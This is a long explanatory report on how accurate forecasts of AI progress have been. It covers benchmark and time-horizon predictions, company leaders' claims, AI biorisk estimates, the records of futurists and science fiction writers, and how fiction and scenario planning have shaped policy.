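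The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents by. Respondents who explained the 30% doubted that AI could give a beginner meaningful help with such a weapon, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard.

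Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. So forecasting next year's benchmarks well is only weak evidence that someone is right about whether AI will match people by 2030.

### Why careful forecasters were too slow

AI progress sped up, and forecasters could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to 2024, when developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR time horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

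If AI models can do one-hour tasks today, in 18 months they would be able to do tasks of about 5 hours at the old pace and 32 hours at the new one. A forecaster who takes the geometric mean will predict 13 hours and be wrong by a factor of about 2.5 whichever pace holds. Todd says that many of his early forecasts were halfway between the trends like this. That hedge was sensible in early 2025, when the faster trend had little data behind it, but harder to defend a year later.

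Even excellent forecasters were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 in the survey, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, as Cotra wrote the next month in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

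Some forecasters have also misread benchmark scores by assuming that low scores rise by a fixed number of points, when they tend to double. Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as though the next step would be another two points, but that rise is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% reaches 12% after two and a half years if it gains two points every six months, but 64% if it doubles every six months. Doubling has to stop as scores near 100%, and forecasters can err there too. Some respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because such scores usually climb quickly in the middle of their range, but it stopped at 81%.

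Time horizons have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, which makes their recent growth more impressive.

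Superforecasters may also have been held back by a habit that serves them well in politics. They assume that things will mostly stay as they are, which is right on most of their questions. On AI benchmarks, where rapid change had become normal, the same assumption would lead them to predict too little progress. That would explain why they trailed in three separate comparisons, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

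### Predictions by company leaders and AI pioneers

Todd judges company leaders less harshly than most. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Only Yudkowsky's came true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which had not happened by September 2025.

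The remaining failed forecast is from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to make modern AI possible. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The ledger's grade is based on employment, but Hinton was also making a claim about accuracy at reading scans, and a machine could outperform radiologists at that while hospitals keep hiring them.

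Earlier pioneers were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The ledger's record and Todd's are compatible because they measure different things. Under a pass-or-fail grade, a prediction that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that never comes true, but eight months hardly matters to a government writing a five-year plan. However, the ledger follows high-profile predictions, and Todd gives a general impression of what leaders said without scoring a complete list. Nobody has published the full record of one leader's forecasts that an adviser would need.

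Company leaders have an advantage in short-term forecasting because they see models before anyone else does and decide what to build next. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, announced that the company had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. Fortune (2026) adds that agents' successful runs of four to eight hours had usually needed a person to step in at least once.

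The deadlines for the leaders' most important predictions have not passed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises these predictions as human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The median expert in LEAP's 2026 survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it happened. The two groups may define human-level AI differently. Predicting the next model correctly, which a leader may already have tried, also takes a different skill from predicting AI in 2029.

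### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

If benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work, the forecasters who underestimated those scores made a smaller mistake than it seems. The writer Ramez Naam argues that they do in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He converted an index that combines many benchmark scores into a METR time horizon, which implied that on 1 September 2026 the best AI could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

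Errors in METR's timing cannot explain gaps of that size. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that variation between the people who did the tasks could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this variation barely affected the doubling time.

The 80% standard explains more. Naam's OpenAI data come from the company's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites the same report as showing that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So their success rate falls from 80% to roughly half only as tasks grow from 12 minutes to a few hours. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs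 finished models.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. Suppose an agent cannot do 15% of the tasks at every length, because the instructions are unclear or it lacks access to a file. To succeed at 80% overall, it must succeed at 94% of the rest, so its measured 80% horizon will be very short even if it does most long tasks well. The 80% figure is the right one for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but the 50% figure is more informative for a laboratory where researchers check the results and throw away the failures.

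Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI said in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of a given length are getting harder, the measured horizon will understate the improvement.

METR accepts part of the criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests the day before Naam's article. These included more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

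Anthropic may be further ahead than the two companies Naam examined. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot determine how much of the acceleration AI caused.

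Naam argues persuasively that a long benchmark horizon does not mean an AI can reliably do ordinary work of that length. But AI revenue, which is not measured by benchmarks, also grew much faster than most forecasters expected. Customers evidently find the systems useful enough to pay for despite their mistakes. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right.

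### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

Biology offers the closest test of how forecasts of capability relate to forecasts of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how to fix failed virus experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

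Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did not expect AI to match virologists on a virology test until after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. *AI and biological risk* gives o3's score as 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

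The next study found the opposite error. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly chose who could use AI models and who had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish all three core tasks:

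| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is about five people without AI and four with it. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the result rules out anything like 27%. The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups of forecasters could be chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

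Within a year, forecasters had greatly underestimated how well AI would do on a written test of laboratory skill and greatly overestimated how much it would help novices do laboratory work. An adviser who had learned only that "forecasters underestimate AI" would have been badly wrong about how much it would help novices.

Experts' risk estimates also did not rise as earlier conditional forecasts had implied. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, AI had passed the virology test that earlier forecasters expected to raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Yet the survey's median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of disaster. Its respondents were mostly not the earlier forecasters, and they may have thought the test mattered less. But a regulator who had planned to act when AI passed the test would have found the experts no more worried than before.

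The specialists in the first study were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody has yet tested this forecast, but a government could act on it without waiting for agreement on the starting risk.

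Events will not soon show who is right about the danger. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will favour a risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1. Accurate forecasts of AI's capabilities don't show whom to believe either, because the people who made them disagree about the risk. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 respondents who had best predicted what AI could do in the laboratory trial. These respondents' median for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, a little below the whole group's, but a quarter of them said 0.01% or less and another quarter said 0.725% or more, which is over 70 times as high.

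## How futurists and science fiction writers have done as forecasters

Most scored forecasts of AI came due within a year or two, but a government regulating a new technology may need to know what will exist in 20 or 50 years. Nobody can yet score recent forecasts that far ahead, so the evidence has to come from old ones. Many of these are by science fiction writers or by futurists, who write about the long-term future for a living. They rarely gave probabilities, so reviewers have had to count hits and misses instead of calculating Brier scores, and reviewers disagree about what a hit is.

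### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2022, had argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was to ask how well past thinkers had predicted the future, so he commissioned Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it.

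Arb ignored the three men's fiction. It gathered 475 files covering about a third of their essays, books and interviews, and searched them for predictions, both with software and by hand. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The contractors also graded each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it), with 4 for predictions that were above trend or unusually detailed.

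These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Difficulty 4 or 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their telephone screens. He also wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke scored about as well, but many of his correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. Karnofsky liked Heinlein's prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another piece in which Heinlein predicted that medicine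 would cure it.

Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". Arb concluded in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI would deserve to be taken seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's. He expects them to be better, because the people who made them stated probabilities and spent far more time on the evidence. Karnofsky already relied heavily on such forecasts, which gave him a reason to favor this conclusion, but he published the full list of predictions and admits that there is no benchmark for a good score.

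Readers disputed some of the marks. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader objected that no central computer flies the planes and thought the prediction a plain miss, and Arb changed the mark to ambiguous. The same reader thought Arb was too harsh on Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Sputnik flew eight years later, but Arb took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people, since he was describing retirement homes on the Moon. Another reader suspected that writers whose ideas had aged badly would never have made it into a "Big Three", which would make the sample look more accurate than science fiction writers in general.

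### The professional futurists

Later that year the programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher review. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and specific enough to judge. The business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu could judge few predictions by Buckminster Fuller, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill, and found none of them correct. John Naisbitt's and Alvin Toffler's predictions were mostly too vague to grade.

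Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the list that one of them had cited and found 4 of its 59 predictions correct, or 7%. The correct predictions tended to be dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. Kurzweil based his bold predictions on exponential growth that he had exaggerated. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year every year. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the gains were not accelerating.

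To find out what works, Luu compared the futurists with accurate forecasters, whom he had to pick from memory. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine predictions, mostly about the following five to ten years, and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no dates that Luu could score, but they foresaw in internal memos that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system. Apart from Caplan, whose reasoning Luu did not examine, these people knew their subjects in detail, and the best studied their own mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything, much like the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study of political experts.

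This is suggestive, but Luu chose the second group because they had been accurate, so any trait they share could be a coincidence. Caplan's record also comes largely from taking the safe side of other people's rash bets, and he won one of them by only a month. Inside knowledge is not enough to make someone a good forecaster. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had information as good as what the company's leaders had a decade earlier, but he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

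From a quick look, pessimists seem to have been no more accurate than optimists. For example, Paul Ehrlich predicted famines for the 1970s, and when they did not occur, he changed the text of his book to "1970s and 1980s".

### One prediction marked twice

According to one passage in Arb's data set, the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" because this will serve important social functions. Arb marked it unambiguously right, understandably, given how many people now write, draw and compose on computers. Luu would leave it out, because a claim that something "may well" happen is true whether or not it does. If the author had written "will", Luu would probably have marked it wrong, since Luu reads predictions literally and nobody could show that people use computers' creative potential to the fullest.

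A few decisions like this can change a writer's score completely. Suppose that five of ten predictions count as right. A stricter marker throws out two of the five because they could not have failed, and marks a third as wrong. The score falls from 50% to two out of eight, or 25%. Near misses matter as well. Counting all of Arb's middle category as misses would lower Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. (That is a little too harsh, since some of those predictions were ambiguous and not wrong.)

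The two reviewers, Karnofsky and Luu, also disagree about data on Kurzweil. Volunteers rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky reports from the published totals that 52% were flatly false, and that the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. He calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so totals across all the ratings mean little. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 (3%) came out as "true". But averaging makes extreme verdicts rare in both directions, because one dissenting rater can pull a prediction towards the middle. Only 32 predictions (30%) came out as "false" by the same method. Luu is right about the flaw in the totals, but the 3% figure makes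 Kurzweil look worse than the raters thought he was.

Differences in how strictly predictions were marked do not fully explain the disagreement, since Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the professional futurists on a strict reading. The rest is probably due to which forecasters were assessed. Someone who sells books about an imminent revolution has to keep predicting one, while the novelists' essays contain many modest claims.

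Luu also rejects Karnofsky's hope that newer forecasts of AI are better because they come with probabilities. In one model that Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025. The model's result can be no more reliable than the estimate of that price drop, which Luu says came from someone without deep expertise in computer chips.

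### Four larger studies

Several researchers have graded longer lists of forecasts, with very different results:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright (2002) | 100 innovations that a 1967 book expected by 2000 | Judges' average rating was at least "okay" | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues (2013) | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | The event came within 30% of the forecast's range | 14% |
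| Mullins (2018) | 435 forecasts 10 or more years ahead, 128 of them about technology | As above, or within the range of dates given | 35% (technology 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti (2018) | 81 military technologies expected by about 2020 | A tested system existed anywhere in the world | 76% |

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published their forecasts in *The Year 2000*. Albright found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while those in every other field did much worse. Kahn and Wiener foresaw satellite broadcasts to people's homes and the spread of computers through business, but they also expected human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

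Kahn and Wiener are among the few early futurists who said how confident they were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. His evidence is a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to about 83%, so the main list must have been above that. If they gave every item 90% and 45% came true, their average Brier score was

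0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. In their defence, the book denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test of timing. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from scenarios and games 30%, and those from asking experts 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the low success rate may reflect that report more than expert forecasting in general.

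Mullins also found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for 10 years, 36% against 34%. The allowance for error grew with the range, which makes this less surprising. A 10-year forecast could be wrong by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. An earlier study that Mullins worked on, Fye and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used the same allowance but found a steep fall, from about 38% for forecasts up to 10 years ahead to 14% for longer ones. The two studies graded different documents, and neither is enough to establish how quickly accuracy declines.

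The highest score comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Ten senior US Army scientists rated the accuracy of 81 forecasts about ground warfare, taken from five 1990s sources, including a thriller. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap and suggested that computing followed steady trends already visible in 1967.

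Their test was generous. A technology counted if one country had built a system and proved it in trials, even if no army used it. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and ignored important technologies that nobody had predicted. The list included two opposing forecasts, that electromagnetic guns would not be available on aircraft and that a gunship would carry one, so one of them was nearly certain to count as correct. Kott and Perconti were senior figures at the Army's research laboratory, which has reason to want long-range forecasts to look useful. Even so, 76% is much better than most people would guess for forecasts of weapons two or three decades ahead.

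Very few studies include a baseline for judging forecasters' scores. Kott and Perconti mention one that does, in which forecasters in 1981 judged whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. They were right about 13. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably had some skill, although random guessing is a weak baseline.

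### Feasibility, timing and consequences

In *Futurism's Track Record* (2014), Muehlhauser gave his impressions from reading many old predictions. He thought that respectable opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible, and that futurists judge this much better. But he found that futurists are often too optimistic about dates, and are as bad as everyone else at predicting how a technology will affect society or which products will sell.

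Nobody has properly compared futurists' forecasts with respectable opinion. That comparison would need a poll of leading scientists from the same year on the same claims, and none of these studies had one. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power fits the pattern, but it is famous because he was wrong. The high score in the military study shows that some forecasters can judge what is possible, but not that generals or professors would have done worse. Futurists have also missed a great deal. Odlyzko notes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that computers and wireless telephones did better than even some of their promoters expected.

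Muehlhauser may be right that forecasters were over-optimistic, even though Mullins found, as did Fye and colleagues, that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Those comparisons leave out events that have never happened, such as the undersea cities and hibernating humans, because they have no date. Forecasters were most over-optimistic about these events.

He has better support on consequences. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, the results were:

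| Writer | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse at predicting effects, although the markers may have found those predictions harder to judge and many of the predictions overlap. This weakness matters a lot when assessing dangers, because the harm a technology does depends on how people use it. Dixon's 1998 predictions show how the error can arise. He was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but did not foresee that they would remove the need for extra lines.

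### How to grade a futurist

1. **Collect every dated claim.** Choose the books or years to search before reading them, so that famous successes get no special treatment. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise. It is also worth listing the most important technologies of the period and checking how many the futurist failed to mention.

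2. **Discard what cannot fail.** Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), also by Muehlhauser, gives good examples. A forecast from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is useless without a definition of reliable. One from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to mark, and was slightly too high. Keep a count of the discards. If they make up most of the list, the futurist has no record to speak of.

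3. **Mark a simple rival on the same list.** The rival might assume that nothing changes or that the existing trend continues. Suppose a futurist gets 12 of 20 claims right and the trend gets 11. If they agreed on 15 claims, only the other five can tell them apart, and the futurist won three of those to the trend's two. That is hardly evidence of skill. It is best to try both rivals, because trends can mislead badly. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, notes that anyone in 1966 who had projected the past pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Only in electronics would they have expected too little.

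4. **Score feasibility, timing and consequences separately.** Dixon's claim about telephone lines was right about the falling cost and wrong about what people would do with it, and a single mark would hide that. Someone who scores well only on feasibility is worth asking whether a dangerous technology can be built, but not how soon it will arrive or how much harm it will do.

Arb took about eight weeks to find and grade the predictions of its three writers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, repeat the job on one newspaper article by Asimov. Each run took about two minutes. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and graded seven of those the same way Arb had. An adviser could now have two models grade the predictions in a futurist's complete works overnight, then read only those on which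 the models disagree, plus a sample of the rest.

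## Using stories and scenarios without being misled by them

Science fiction writers have a patchy record as forecasters, but a story can be useful without being an accurate prediction. Stories have raised possibilities that nobody had listed, and have made dangers that specialists already knew about feel real to people with the power to act. People are misled when they treat a story as evidence of how likely something is, because the details that make the story convincing also make it less probable.

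### Wells, Szilard and the secret patent

In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Wells took the science from a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. He described the danger 25 years before any government began serious work on such a bomb.

Many accounts credit Wells's novel with inspiring the nuclear chain reaction, but Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of it, did not. He recalled that the book made a great impression on him in 1932, but that he took it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* points instead to his talks with Otto Mandl, a timber merchant who thought humanity could escape its endless wars by trying to leave the Earth.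 Szilard told Mandl that anyone who wanted to help with that should go into nuclear physics. But by his own account, he thought no more about Mandl or Wells until September 1933, when he read Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power.

The novel did affect what Szilard did next. When he applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he wanted to keep it secret because he knew what it would mean. He later explained, "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949. Szilard was recalling his own motives decades later, but he had no obvious reason to share the credit with a novelist. Reading Wells probably made him take the consequences of the chain reaction seriously, although the idea itself came from physics.

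### *WarGames* and *The Cobra Event*

*WarGames* is a 1983 film about a teenager who hacks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* collects the memories of people who were involved. One of the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were old friends of the Reagans, arranged for the president to see it at Camp David on 4 June, the day after its release. Four days later Reagan described the plot to a room of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

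The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan's question set off 15 months of memos, studies and meetings. They ended in NSDD-145, a 1984 presidential directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. But that article and MEL Magazine's both rely on Kaplan, so they do not independently confirm his account.

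An early draft of the directive and a CIA official's covering note from September 1983 allow a partial check. The note on *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) says that a White House staffer had set up a group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 12 weeks after Reagan's question. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, had prepared a draft that extended the policy to computers.

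The timing fits Kaplan's story, but neither the note nor the draft mentions the film. The NSA also had its own reason to want the change, because the draft gave it a much larger role, which the CIA official described as controversial. The government might well have updated a six-year-old policy anyway. The film probably sped up the work and may have widened its scope, but there is no proof that the directive depended on it.

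The film's influence on Congress is easier to see. Committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law against hacking.

Specialists already knew about the risk the film showed. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years without much effect. When he advised the film's writers, he told them that officers who said their systems were sealed off often left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached the president through one of those writers, whose parents used to have the Reagans to dinner.

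*The Cobra Event* (1997), a novel by the journalist Richard Preston about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, had a similar effect on President Bill Clinton. The *New York Times* reported in April 1998 that the book had so alarmed Clinton that he asked intelligence experts whether the plot was credible. He met a group of outside scientists at the White House that month, and in May he announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians.

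There is good evidence that the novel got Clinton's attention, but much weaker evidence that it changed policy. He had already signed a counterterrorism directive in June 1995, three months after a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Congress had paid for cities to train for such attacks since 1996. In March 1998 officials did badly in an exercise about an engineered virus, which would have worried Clinton even if he had not read the novel.

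In both cases the story led a president to ask a question, and people who already knew the subject answered it. This was a sound use of fiction because the answer did not depend on the plot. Without expert answers, a story can move people just as strongly towards a mistake. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming brings on an ice age within days, which is physically impossible. Anthony Leiserowitz nevertheless found that people who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than people who had not, though worried people may also have been more likely to see it. Science fiction also helped inspire Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, on which his administration spent billions of dollars although the technology was nowhere near ready.

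David Kirby, a social scientist who studies science advisers in Hollywood, told MEL Magazine that many of them hope to scare the public into supporting their cause. The advisers on two 1998 asteroid films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, wanted people to take the danger seriously. They may have been right about asteroids, but an official moved by a film should find out who advised on it and what they wanted.

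### How planners write stories on purpose

Organisations can also commission stories instead of waiting for a novelist. The best-known method comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led scenario planning in the early 1970s. He described it in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. In outline, the planners:

1. Separate what has already been settled from what is still open. Wack compared this to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges: once it has fallen, people downstream can be sure of a flood within days.
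2. Work out what each main player will want to do. Wack's team noticed that some oil exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground.
3. Write a few stories that share the settled facts and differ on the open questions.
4. Show managers what their own expectations would require. Shell's managers expected plentiful cheap oil, and the team argued that this would take several miracles at once.
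5. Have managers test their plans against every story.

Shell's directors saw the stories in September 1972. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut supplies, and within three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack thought Shell had adapted faster than its rivals, especially in refining.

This is the most famous success of scenario planning, but the evidence for it is thin. Wack was judging his own work, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without him. Others also saw the crisis coming. In April 1973 James Akins, an oil specialist at the US State Department, published an article titled "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here". Because Wack deliberately gave no probabilities, nobody can score his scenarios.

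In the Red Team Défense programme, which ran from 2020 to 2023, France's defence ministry hired about ten science fiction writers and illustrators to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Officials chose a theme, the writers drafted a story, and academics from the university Paris Sciences et Lettres helped keep the science plausible. Officers and engineers then worked out how the armed forces might respond. In one story, people live inside personalised versions of reality, so the army struggles to persuade a city to evacuate after a biological attack. The ministry published some of the stories and kept others secret to avoid giving enemies ideas.

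Threatcasting is a one- or two-day exercise that the futurist Brian David Johnson developed and now runs at Arizona State University. Experts first give short briefings on subjects such as AI or demography. Small groups then combine points from the briefings into a story about a named person, in a specific place, who faces a threat about ten years from now. They work backwards from that event to the present, listing "gates", actions defenders could take to prevent or soften it, and "flags", signs outside the defenders' control that it is getting closer. Finally, the organisers look for gates and flags that appear in many of the stories. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point has turned some of the results into comics for soldiers.

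There seems to be no public evaluation of whether Red Team Défense or threatcasting has led to better decisions, or of how often the threats they describe have appeared. Outsiders can't check the French stories that are secret. Threatcasting would be fairly easy to test, because its workshops have produced dated lists of flags for long enough to count how many have happened.

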